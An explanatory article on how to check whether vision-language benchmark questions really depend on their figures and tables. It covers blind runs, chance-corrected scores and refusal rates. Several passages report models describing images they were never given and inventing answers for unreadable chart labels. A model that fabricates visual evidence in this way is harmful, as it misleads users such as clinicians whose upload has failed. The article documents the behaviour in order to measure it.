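# Making multimodal benchmark questions depend on their figures and tables

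## How a question about a figure can be answered without it

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and replies in text. People use these models to read medical scans, charts in scientific papers and tables in company reports. To measure how well the models do this, researchers run them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. An item is one benchmark question together with its image, its correct answer and any answer options.

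A model can work out, guess or remember the answers to many items in these benchmarks from the text alone. The score therefore reflects both how well the model reads images, which the designers intend to measure, and how well it answers without them.

In a multiple-choice item, the model picks from a list of options. In an open item, it writes a word, a number or a short phrase, and a program or a second model grades the answer. The chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and close to zero for most open questions. Where the number of options varies, the chance level must be calculated item by item. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) does this for six benchmarks of questions about videos and reports chance levels from 12.8% to 37.3%. Without the video, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash kept 51% of its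 usual accuracy on average, but only 29% of its accuracy above chance.

A model's text-only score is its accuracy when it is given the question, the options and any caption, but not the image. The image gain is the same model's accuracy with the image minus its text-only score on the same items. *WikiMixQA* (Foroutan, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) reports both scores for 1,000 four-option questions about tables and charts from Wikipedia. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 33% without the tables and charts and 71% with them, an image gain of 38 points.

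An image gain can mislead if nobody checks it against chance. In the same experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 0.4% without the evidence and 23% with it. That is a gain of almost 23 points, but 23% is slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. The score near zero most likely means that the model gave no usable letter at all without the evidence, in which case the gain shows only that it started giving letters.

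### What a correct answer shows

In an invented example, an agronomy paper has a bar chart of wheat yield in tonnes per hectare, with one bar each for plots given no fertiliser (3.0), compost (4.5) and mineral fertiliser (4.2). The values are not printed on the chart, so a reader has to estimate them from the axis. The caption is "Wheat yield under three treatments. Compost gave the highest yield."

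Visual dependence is the degree to which a correct answer to an item requires its image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gives the idea a formal version: the information that the image carries about the answer once the question is known. For a question $Q$, an image $V$ and an answer $A$, the usual way to write this quantity is

$$I(A;V\mid Q) = H(A\mid Q) - H(A\mid Q,V),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. Suppose a question about the wheat chart has four options and a reader finds them equally likely. The uncertainty is 2 bits, a look at the chart removes all of it, and the chart was worth 2 bits. Now suppose the wording already leaves the reader 97% sure of one option, with 1% on each of the others. Only about a quarter of a bit remains for the chart to remove. Training does little to push a model towards the image in such cases: *Teaching Vision-Language Models to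 Decline* argues that a model which ignores the image does almost as well on the standard training objective as one which uses it.

The measure depends on who is answering. An agronomist can guess things about wheat that a schoolchild cannot, and a large language model has been trained on more agronomy than most people have read. The measure also varies by subject. Across the ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image, though that share includes lucky guesses and so overstates what the five could reliably do.

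Three claims about an item are easy to confuse but need different evidence: that the image contains the answer, that answering the question requires the image, and that a particular model used the image.

Having someone read the answer off an image is enough to show that the image contains it. *HakushoBench* (Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) did this for 2,053 questions about charts and tables from Japanese government white papers. A second annotator saw only the image and the question, and the item was accepted if the two annotators' answers matched. But a match doesn't show that the answer *requires* the image, since the second annotator might have reached the same answer from the question alone. Testing that requires removing the image.

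It is harder still to tell whether a model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of models that answer as if they had seen a missing image, acknowledges that the answer alone does not reveal this, and compares a model's responses with and without the image as a proxy. The model's explanation is not enough to tell either. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions that models wrote with an image and those they wrote without one. *Chartographer* (2026) proposes a behavioural standard, which is that the answer should change accordingly when the data in the chart change. On existing chart benchmarks, models that succeeded on the original chart often failed on the altered one.

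If a question can't be answered without its chart, a model that scores well above chance must have got the chart's content from somewhere, most obviously by looking at it. A correct answer doesn't show whether the model used the chart when the question can be answered without it. A benchmark designer's main task is therefore to establish that the questions require their charts.

### Five questions about one bar chart

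A shortcut is any way of reaching the correct answer without using the image that the question is meant to test. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, use nearly the same definition and add that it does not matter where the pattern behind the shortcut comes from. Each of the five questions below about the wheat chart is open to a different shortcut.

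| Question | Correct answer | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Which treatment gave the lowest yield? | No fertiliser | General knowledge |
| How much higher was the yield with compost than with no fertiliser: 1.5, 60, 200 or 900 tonnes per hectare? | 1.5 | Wording or implausible options |
| How many treatments gave more than 4 tonnes per hectare? | 2 | Frequent answers in the benchmark |
| What was the yield with mineral fertiliser? | 4.2 tonnes per hectare | An item memorised from training data |
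| Which treatment gave the highest yield? | Compost | Caption leakage |

Anyone who knows what fertiliser is for can answer the question about the lowest yield without seeing the chart. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) found a question in an existing benchmark for which the picture is irrelevant, "What is the capital of Nebraska?" A model's expectation about the answer, formed from the question's wording and the model's training, is called a language prior. The prior gives the right answer only when it matches the picture. If the fertilised plots had done worst, the same prior would produce a wrong answer, and the question would be a decent test of chart reading.

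The wrong options give away the answer to the question about compost, since no wheat field yields an extra 60 tonnes per hectare. A question's wording can give away the answer even without options, as in "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?", a real item in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), which concerns microscope slides of tissue, checked about 149,000 questions for two subtler cues. One was a correct option longer than all the others, and fixing it meant rewriting the options of 25,496 questions. Some correct options will be the longest by chance, so not all of these cues necessarily helped anyone. The other was question text that already contained the finding, which led to 12,534 more rewrites. Exploiting such cues does not require a language model. Piercy and colleagues wrote a fixed procedure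 that uses only the question and option text, and it beat chance by 2.9 to 9.7 points on their video benchmarks.

The counting question has no such giveaway, so a reader who has never seen the benchmark would have to guess among 0, 1, 2 and 3. But if the answer to most of the benchmark's counting questions is 2, as it is for over half of those in the spatial benchmark VSI-Bench, a model that has learned this pattern will answer 2 and be right more often than not. It could learn the pattern from training questions from the same source, without having seen this question.

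The value of 4.2 tonnes for mineral fertiliser can't be worked out from the question's wording or from general agronomy. A model that gives it without the chart has probably seen it before, either in the benchmark item or in the paper that the chart came from. Memorisation is hard to prove from outside, though. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* reports that a model called Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% without images on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions in 30 subjects. This was 17.9 points more than the language model inside it scored. The researchers take the gap as a sign that benchmark items had leaked into the multimodal training data. They may be right, but the inner language model's score rose from 25.7% to 35.1% when they added two worked examples to its prompt to reduce refusals and tidy up the answer format. So perhaps half of the gap had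 nothing to do with memory. Piercy and colleagues take a stricter view, that an above-chance score without the video cannot by itself separate memorised items from priors or from flaws in the questions.

The last way to answer without the figure is caption leakage, where the caption or surrounding text states the answer. The question about the highest yield is a clear example. General knowledge might well suggest mineral fertiliser, which is wrong, so a model that has not seen the bars needs the caption to answer correctly.

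Questions about scientific figures are especially likely to be answerable from the surrounding text. *Five Years of SciCap* (2025), a retrospective on a project that trained models to write figure captions, traced roughly 75% of caption words to the paragraphs that mention the figure or to text printed inside the figure. A summarisation model that saw only those paragraphs wrote good captions without the figure. If so much of a caption comes from the prose, much of what a question-writer finds interesting about the figure will be there too. *DR Pixel* (2026), a project on research assistants that read papers as page images, checks for this overlap before any questions are written. A model lists the facts visible in a figure and flags each one that the caption or nearby text already contains, so that the researchers can keep the rest.

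Models differ in how much they rely on a caption when they also have the figure. Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, planted two or three false claims in the captions of scientific charts and checked whether the models' descriptions followed the caption or the picture. On a scale where 1 means always following the picture, the small Phi-4 Multimodal scored 0.05. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly followed the picture. But a strong model may look at the picture even when it could answer a question without it, so this behaviour does not make the question depend on the figure.

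### Tables as pictures and tables as text

Tables need a further distinction because their content is already words and numbers. If the wheat chart were a three-row table, a researcher could test for the shortcuts above by removing the table entirely and seeing whether a model still answers. The researcher could also replace the picture of the table with its cells, typed into the prompt. A model that then subtracts 3.0 from 4.5 has reasoned correctly over the table without reading an image. Typing in the cells changes the evidence path, which is the form in which image content reaches the part of the system that answers.

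Sugiura and colleagues ran both tests on their white-paper questions, using Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model.

| What the model received with the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original image | 42.6% |
| Text extracted from the image by software | 28.2% |
| Nothing | 6.1% |

The benchmark uses only open questions because a model can get multiple-choice and yes/no questions right by guessing. The 6.1% therefore means that these questions depend on their charts and tables. But the extracted text alone recovers 22 of the 36.5 points gained from the image, or roughly three-fifths. Some of the rest must come from things the text lacks, such as layout, colour and position, and some from mistakes in the extraction. The experiment does not separate the two. It also pools charts with tables, and the share recovered from text would presumably be higher for tables alone.

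Where the extraction is perfect, the picture can lose its advantage altogether. Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TABVERSE*, took 700 questions and gave models the same table either as text, in formats such as HTML, or as a picture. Gemini 3 Flash scored 65.7% from HTML text and 65.4% from the corresponding picture; GPT-5.2 scored 57.4% and 54.6%. Qwen3-30B, a language model with no vision, answered 51.1% from the HTML. (The set deliberately mixes easy and hard questions in equal parts, so the comparison between formats matters more than the levels.)

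*Uncovering Limitations of Large Language Models in Information Seeking from Tables* (2024) removed the tables from 500 questions to see whether language models could answer from what they already knew of Wikipedia. Accuracy fell almost to random, so the questions depended heavily on their tables. But they didn't test visual reading, because the models had been given the tables as text.

### The 2015 baselines and what came after

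Concern about all this is as old as the task. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, introduced the first large dataset for visual question answering, with three questions for each of 204,721 photographs. They tried to head off the problem by telling the crowd workers who wrote the questions to stump a "smart robot" and to ask only things that required the image. Then they measured how far the precaution had worked, by having both neural networks and people answer with parts of the input missing. These are the results for open answers:

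| Who answered | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that always says "yes" | None | 29.7% |
| Neural network | Question | 50.4% |
| The same design with image features | Question and image | 57.8% |
| People | Question | 40.8% |
| People | Question and a caption | 57.5% |
| People | Question and image | 83.3% |

Seeing the image raised accuracy by 42 points for people and 7 for the best network. A simpler question-only network scored 48.8%, almost as high as the one in the table. With 18 answer options, the simpler network scored 54.8%, compared with 62.7% for the best network with the image.

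The question-only network scored nearly ten points higher than people given the same input. It surely had less knowledge of the world than they did, but it had been trained on several hundred thousand questions from the same source, and some answers were very common. "Yes" made up 59% of yes/no answers, and "2" made up 26% of numeric answers. In the caption row, a one-sentence description of the photograph recovered about two-fifths of what people gained from seeing it. Those captions were generic descriptions, whereas a scientific caption often states the main result, so leakage from scientific captions could easily be worse.

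The second version of the dataset, in 2017, made guessing the most frequent answer less effective by pairing similar images that call for different answers. Large language models then made it easier to answer from general knowledge instead. Brown and colleagues compared one family of vision-language models at three sizes of the inner language model. On MMMU, using the largest language model raised the score more than turning on vision did. On VSI-Bench, which asks about distances and counts in particular rooms, text-only scores stayed flat as the models grew, as would be expected if general knowledge doesn't help with such questions. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image.

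Newer and cheaper models do about as well. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five small commercial and open models only the text of 18 benchmarks. Average accuracy was 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams. For larger models, Asadi and colleagues report that four leading systems of 2025 kept 70–80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks when the images were removed. That ratio isn't corrected for chance, and one of the six benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, where random guessing would get half right. The corrected share is lower, but still large enough to cast doubt on the original scores.

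### Why inflated scores matter

If shortcuts raised every model's score by the same few points, leaderboard scores would be too high but the ranking would still be correct, and a buyer choosing between models would lose little. There is some evidence that this happens. Yuan and colleagues cut their 23,250 items to 7,262, removing those that models could answer from text along with others that were too easy or faulty. The ranking of 27 models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the identical order).

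Rankings among strong models are less reliable. Asadi and colleagues removed every item that any of three models had answered correctly without its image, and rankings changed on two of three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, GPT-5.1 had led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 76% to 68%, but it trailed by one point on the remaining items. This is compatible with the finding on the 27 models, which range from very weak to very good. Shortcuts would have to be extremely uneven to reorder most of them, but two leading models are separated by only a few points. Inflated scores also obscure why a model improved. A new version could score higher on MMMU because its language model has more knowledge, so the higher score wouldn't show whether it reads charts any better.

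Comparisons with human experts are distorted more, because people and models bring different advantages to the test. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On the held-out test, it outscored every leading vision-language model and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison was unequal, because the model had trained on hundreds of thousands of the benchmark's questions and the radiologists had not. Any claim that a model "beats radiologists" on such a benchmark has the same problem, unless someone has first measured the score without the images.

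Benchmark scores also inform the decision to rely on a model for real work, where the shortcuts may be missing. *MedQA-MM* (2026) found that in six medical datasets, the question text and answer options together provide strong shortcuts to the answer without the image. A doctor with a new scan has no list of four options to give the model. A researcher is often interested in a new chart because the result might be unexpected, and if it is, a language prior favors the wrong answer.

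High accuracy is also a poor guide to what a model does when it cannot see the information it needs. Oamen and colleagues blurred labels in scientific charts that could not be recovered from context, then asked about them. GPT-5.2, which had answered 78.4% of reasoning questions about the intact charts correctly, made up an answer in 96% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 81.0% on the same reasoning questions, admitted uncertainty in 71%. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from medical images that did not exist, its answers were skewed towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. In a hospital, a model could produce a similar report if an image failed to upload and nobody was alerted.

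## Testing models with the image removed

The most direct way to measure how much a benchmark depends on its images is to run the same model on it twice, once as published and once without the images. The second run, called the blind run, gives the text-only score. Small choices about the prompt and the scoring can change the result by 20 points or more.

### Running the test

For a question about a figure, the tester first removes the picture and any text that software has extracted from it. The caption normally stays, because answering from the caption is one of the shortcuts being tested. Running the test again without the caption shows how much of the score came from it.

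Only the image should differ between the two runs. In the *Mirage* experiments, Asadi and colleagues sent identical instructions and questions in both runs and left out the images in one. For MMMU-Pro, they told the model that the questions came from that dataset, asked for an answer based on the provided images, and added "You MUST select exactly one answer," which discourages a model from declining. They found that merely mentioning the benchmark's name raised accuracy significantly, and they suspect that the models had picked up the benchmarks' patterns, and some leaked test questions, during training.

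Other prompts reveal more. In Nalandadata's *BLINDSPOT*, a 2026 dataset of 181 biology diagrams with their labels erased, the model has to name every part that a line points to. When the image is removed, the prompt still names the diagram's subject, so a model told that it is a kidney can list the parts of a kidney.

The opposite mistake is to leave a trace of the missing image. In *Seeing Is Solving*, Croteau and Heffernan removed the figures from 376 middle-school mathematics problems and anonymised any HTML image tags in the text. Even an anonymised tag could signal to a model that something is missing.

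The model's settings should also be the same with and without images. Asadi and colleagues set OpenAI's model to high reasoning effort with images but medium effort without them, because high effort sometimes sent the blind model into endless loops. (They give this setting for "GPT-5", but the benchmark results are for GPT-5.1.) They saw no significant difference between the two settings on the datasets they checked. If the lower effort did reduce accuracy, the blind scores are too low, and the real dependence on text is greater than they reported.

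A blind model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline, so the test needs a rule for scoring refusals. Croteau and Heffernan counted a refusal as incorrect but also reported it separately. Counting it as incorrect makes sense for tutoring software, where the student gets no answer either way. It is misleading as a measure of how answerable the questions are, because a model that declines might have guessed well. In 2024, *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* reported that GPT-4 Turbo scored 10.1% without images on the SEED benchmark, where chance is 24.3%. When two worked examples were added to the prompt, partly to reduce refusals, the score on the same questions rose to 26.8%.

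The last choice is how many answers to collect. Croteau and Heffernan ran each problem three times per condition, which gave 1,128 answers per model. Repeated runs average out a model's randomness, but not the error that comes from which items happen to be in the benchmark. For an accuracy $A$ on $n$ items, that error is about $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$. With a score near 50%, it is 1.2 points for 1,730 items and 3.5 points for 200, so an image gain of a few points on a small benchmark means very little. Comparing the runs with and without images item by item usually gives a tighter estimate than treating them as unrelated samples.

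### What happened in the Mirage experiments

Asadi and colleagues used silent removal, which they call mirage mode. They withheld the image without telling the model. Their first test measured how often a model notices that the image is missing. For it they wrote Phantom-0, 200 open questions about images that do not exist, with ten in each of 20 categories. One of them is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" Each model received only the question. GPT-5 read every response and flagged those that mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that it did not flag.

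Every frontier model in the test, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had an average rate above 60%. With extra instructions typical of benchmark prompts, most models reached 90–100%. The measure is a bit crude, because a response that declined on safety grounds without mentioning the image would probably count as a mirage, and because each category has only ten questions, so its rate can only move in steps of ten points. Neither problem is likely to explain rates this high.

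The second experiment tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME are general benchmarks. The other three are biomedical: VQA-RAD on radiology, MicroVQA on microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM on clinical cases. Without images, the models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy. The share kept on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top of that range.

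Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added. Their own counts contradict this. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions correctly without images, or about 32%, and scored 68.8% with them, so the images added more than the model scored without them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. On VQA-RAD, which has 430 yes/no questions, the claim is almost certain to hold, because random guessing scores about 50% without images and leaves at most about 50 points for images to add.

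The researchers conclude that the usual way of testing often can't distinguish visual understanding from good inference without the image. They do not claim that models never use images or that every high score is invalid. They also describe their explanation of why models behave this way as inferential, since they did not look inside the models.

### Telling the model to guess

In a told-to-guess test, the prompt says that the image is missing and asks for a best guess. This is a common way to find questions that don't need their images. Asadi and colleagues compared it with silent removal on GPT-5.1 by adding two sentences to the instructions, which said that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower than with silent removal on all three benchmarks. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, silent removal gave the higher score in 23 and the told-to-guess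 test in five, with two ties. If neither method tended to give higher scores, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries.

Their explanation is that when the model treats the image as missing, it reasons cautiously from the obvious clues in the question. Otherwise, it makes up an image that fits the question, and in doing so draws on patterns in the benchmark that it would not use if it treated the image as missing.

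That may be right, but the prompt's wording could also explain the result. The added sentences contradict the original instruction to answer from the provided image, which is still in the prompt. The model also has to write a reason, and the word "guess" might reduce its effort. Separating these effects would require testing each change on its own, and the comparison covers only one model.

Whatever the explanation, a designer who asks models to guess and keeps every question they get wrong will keep some questions that the same models can answer when the image is silently removed. But silent removal can also produce a misleadingly low score if the model notices that the image is missing and declines to answer. It is safer to run both tests and take the higher score.

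### Blank images and wrong images

Some models don't work without an image. In 2024, *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* dropped the image from the input for most of the models it tested, but had to give Gemini Pro Vision and CogVLM-Chat a plain grey picture instead. Random noise would serve the same purpose. Neither substitute is quite the same as silent removal, since a model can detect that a grey rectangle contains no chart. A blank image probably falls somewhere between silent removal and telling the model that the image is missing, so a ranking that mixes blank images with silent removal is a little unfair.

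An image from another item keeps the input looking normal and tests something different. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *ENGINTERVENE*, did this with 3,229 questions about engineering drawings, diagrams and photographs. Each replacement came from the same engineering field and the same type of task, so it looked plausible but belonged to a different question. These are the average scores, in percent, over four types of task:

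| Model | Correct image | No image | Another item's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.4 | 37.6 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.3 | 35.7 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 49.5 | 36.2 | 29.3 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 48.0 | 38.6 | 18.5 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 39.2 | 31.4 | 27.7 |

A model that ignored images would get the same score in all three columns. All five models did worse with the wrong image than with none, so they were using the images. Scores fell by 8 to 13 points when the image was removed, and by a further 4 to 20 when the wrong image was shown instead. The wrong image lowered scores most on open questions about how the parts of a system connect and work together, where the average fell from 26.7% without an image to 10.7%. The models described components from the wrong picture and lost marks for it under the grading scheme.

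This also means that testing with a wrong image can't replace testing with no image. Compared with no image, the correct image helped Qwen3.8 most, by 13.3 points, and helped Gemma by only 9.5. Compared with the wrong image, it seems to have helped Gemma most, by 29.5 points, because the wrong image misled Gemma most easily. The comparison with no image shows how much the answers depend on the image, while the comparison with a wrong image also reflects how much the model relies on any image it receives.

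An average can also hide differences between types of question. Gemma's partial-credit score on questions about proposed design changes was 51.3% both with and without the image. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the text of these questions is enough to earn partial credit because it already states the goal, the proposed change and the conditions to preserve. Across the five models, the average share of fully correct answers to these questions fell slightly without images, from 15.6% to 13.5%.

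### Gain, leakage and the mirage score

With $A_{\text{img}}$ for a model's accuracy with the image and $A_{\text{text}}$ for its text-only score, the image gain is

$$G = A_{\text{img}} - A_{\text{text}}.$$

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, which introduced a benchmark called MMStar, uses the same formula under the name multi-modal gain. It adds a second measure, multi-modal leakage, which compares the text-only score with that of the language model inside the system before any training on images, $A_{\text{LM}}$:

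$$L = \max(0,\; A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{LM}}).$$

This comparison is the basis for the suspicion that Sphinx-X-MoE had seen benchmark items in training, but when the inner language model refuses to answer, its score drops and the measured leakage rises. The 2024 model Monkey-Chat scored 36.1% on SEED without images, while the language model inside it, Qwen-7B, scored 7.6%, a leakage of 28.5 points. But 7.6% is far below chance, and Qwen-7B scored 32.6% when given two worked examples, which reduces the leakage to 3.5 points. The formula also turns every negative difference into zero, so random error tends to push the average leakage up.

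The mirage score of Asadi and colleagues is a ratio:

$$M = \frac{A_{\text{text}}}{A_{\text{img}}} \times 100\%.$$

GPT-5.1 answered 829 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions correctly without images, or 47.9%, and scored 76.0% with them. Its mirage score is therefore 63%. This sounds as though nearly two-thirds of its ability on the benchmark had nothing to do with images. But the ratio ignores chance, which is 25% with four options. Subtracting the chance level $c$ from both scores gives a fairer ratio:

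$$M_c = \frac{A_{\text{text}} - c}{A_{\text{img}} - c} \times 100\% = \frac{47.9 - 25}{76.0 - 25} \times 100\% \approx 45\%.$$

So a little under half of what GPT-5.1 achieved beyond guessing survived the loss of the images.

The correction is accurate only if $c$ is, so the number of options has to be checked first. Asadi and colleagues describe their version of MMMU-Pro as having four options, but the benchmark also comes in a version with up to ten. If chance were 10%, the same two scores would give 57%. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM have five options according to the paper, so chance is 20%. The results for the three models whose counts the paper gives are as follows.

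| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
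| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

Correcting for chance lowers the average mirage score from 63% to 47%. That is still high for models that couldn't see the images, but it is well below the headline 70–80%, which also covers Claude Opus 4.5, the two video benchmarks and VQA-RAD. Guessing inflates the score most on VQA-RAD's yes/no questions. A model that scores 50% without the scans and 70% with them has a mirage score of 71%, but 50% is what it would get by chance, so its corrected score is zero. Guessing must account for some of the apparent weakness of medical benchmarks.

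Chance affects the image gain differently. It cancels out of the subtraction, but lucky guesses still shrink the gap, because a blind model gets some credit for items that it could only solve with the image. If every item is either one the model can solve or one on which it guesses at random, then the share it can solve is

$$k = \frac{A - c}{1 - c}.$$

For GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, $k$ rises from 31% without images to 68% with them, a gain of about 37 points, while the plain difference in accuracy is 28 points. These values of $k$ are only approximate because real models rule out some options and guess among the rest. None of these corrections work when accuracy with the image is close to chance, since the denominator of $M_c$ is then tiny or negative. They also assume that the model answers every question.

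That assumption may be wrong for Gemini 3 Pro, which has the highest score with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them. It may rely more on the images, or it may have detected that they were missing more often and refused to answer, despite the instruction to pick an answer. The counts of correct answers can't distinguish between these explanations, which is a good reason to publish the number of refusals next to them.

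### How often models decline

Results from Nalandadata show that refusals can badly distort a comparison. The score compares the model's list of parts with the answer key and ignores position, so a correct name gets credit whichever line it belongs to. Given the diagram and its subject, Claude Opus 5 scored 55.1% and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 50.7%. Without the diagram, Claude Opus 5 never declined and scored 39.9%, while GPT-5.6 Luna declined 81% of the time and scored 4.5%.

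Luna's image gain was 46.2 points and Opus 5's was 15.2, but most of that gap arose because Luna refused more often to answer without the image. If the refusals scored zero, the answers Luna did give averaged about 24%, so it could name some of the labels without the diagram. Opus 5's result is more informative about the items, because it shows that a model can name many of the parts without the diagram. Luna's behaviour is much better for a user whose upload has failed. Nalandadata's headline is that eight of nine models kept 70–100% of their score without the diagram. Its results show that seven of eight did, with Luna the exception, because Anthropic had retired one of the nine models before the blind run.

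Croteau and Heffernan gave their 376 problems to six models from OpenAI and xAI, including GPT-4o, o3 and Grok 4. Without the figures, each model declined to answer in 95.4% to 98.9% of runs and answered correctly in only 0.9% to 2.7%.

This differs sharply from Phantom-0, where models usually described images that weren't there. The prompt is one likely reason. Croteau and Heffernan asked for a structured reply with a field for whether the problem was solvable, and told the models to use that field and list what was missing if they lacked information. The problems also needed specific numbers from the figure, and few could be answered by elimination. The two studies used different models, prompts and questions, so comparing them doesn't show how much each difference mattered.

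In one problem, Kiran bends some wire around an 8-by-10-inch rectangle to make a picture frame, and the student must find the perimeter. The figure shows that the wire forms a row of semicircular bumps, which makes the answer 62.8 inches. In one run without the figure, o3 assumed a plain rectangle and answered 36. Grok 4 declined to answer and asked for a description of the wire's path.

The change in a model's refusal rate when figures are removed is better evidence that it noticed they were missing than a high refusal rate alone, because models also refuse when the figures are present. With the figures in place, the same models still declined in 6.7% to 31.7% of runs, and Grok 4 refused most often in both conditions.

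Figures in real documents are more often damaged than missing. In a blurred-label experiment by Oamen and colleagues, GPT-5.2 made up answers in 96% of cases. The researchers also compared direct questions with open requests to describe the chart. GPT-5.2 acknowledged the unreadable label in 23% of its descriptions but in only 8% of its replies to a direct question. (The 8% and the 96% overlap because a model can admit doubt and still invent an answer.) Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern, acknowledging the label in 59% of descriptions and 71% of direct replies. So a test that only asks direct questions, as nearly all benchmarks do, may make some models seem less likely to acknowledge unreadable content than they are in other uses.

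When nothing else in the chart revealed the blurred label, the models' made-up answers were correct only 5–14% of the time. When a reader could work out the label from the rest of the chart, for instance from the spacing of an axis, they were correct 14–66% of the time. Bluffing by a model is therefore a separate problem from shortcuts in the questions. A model can bluff on almost every question and still score close to zero, in which case the fault is in the model rather than the questions.

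Oamen and colleagues also tested questions with a false premise, such as how a result compares with a benchmark line that isn't in the chart. On a scale where 1 means always rejecting the premise, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.88 on questions about non-existent elements, GPT-5.2 0.77 and Phi-4 Multimodal 0.04. Silent removal creates a similar false premise, since the question assumes there is a picture. How a model handles that premise affects its blind score, regardless of its subject knowledge.

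### A fault of the model or of the question?

Asadi and colleagues argue that a well-grounded model should refuse to answer when the image is missing and ask for it. That is reasonable to expect of a medical assistant, but their benchmark prompts told the models to pick an answer. A model that picks the most plausible option has followed its instructions, and if it is right far more often than chance, the problem is with the questions.

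A model tested without the image is at fault when it claims to have seen it. If the model is asked which of the three wheat treatments gave the lowest yield but isn't given the chart, "Probably no fertiliser" is a sensible guess. "The bar for no fertiliser reaches 3 tonnes" is a fabrication, even though it happens to be true. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two, so it helps to run two tests. The first judges the questions by requiring an answer and counting how many are right. The second judges the model by allowing it to decline and counting how often it does.

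Exam questions can seem to need their images and still be easy to guess without them. For *VMMU*, Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025) collected 2,548 multiple-choice questions from Vietnamese school-leaving exams, driving tests and IQ tests, and tried to keep only those that needed a diagram, chart or other picture. OpenAI's o3, with human verification, later found that the text alone determined the answer for just 7% of them. Yet five commercial models averaged 51.47% without the pictures and 72.7% with them, against a chance level of 25.92%. They therefore kept about 55% of their above-chance performance when the pictures were removed. Solving the 7% and guessing at random on the rest would have given them a score of around 31%.

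The check tested whether the text *determines* the answer, and for most of these questions it doesn't. But even when a model needs the image to be certain of the answer, it may be able to rule out two implausible options without it. Dang and colleagues classified two models' responses without the image by how the model reached its answer. Elimination and subject knowledge accounted for 63% of Claude Sonnet 4's responses and 78% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Even the Claude Sonnet 4 responses that they classed as random guesses were right 36% of the time, so something in the text was helping there too.

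They argue that this is ordinary exam technique and not a flaw in the benchmark, and a good student would certainly do the same. But the benchmark is meant to measure whether models can combine text and pictures. If a model can get half the marks without the pictures, the benchmark is also measuring other things.

Memorisation is harder to assign to either side. In 253 blind responses, Gemini 3 Pro's output included a claim to remember the question, but only 54% of those responses were correct, and the researchers could match just 56 to the original exams. They conclude that contamination is small, but this covers only reported memories, and a model might well reproduce a memorised answer without mentioning its source. When memory is the cause, the question may have been good when it was written, and it would still work for a model that had not seen it in training.

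If only one of five models answers a question correctly without its image, that could easily be luck. Agreement between models is better evidence that the question doesn't need the image. All five models answered 497 of the Vietnamese questions correctly without the pictures, compared with about three expected if they had been guessing independently. Those questions are almost certainly answerable from the text, or so widely published that every model has learned them.

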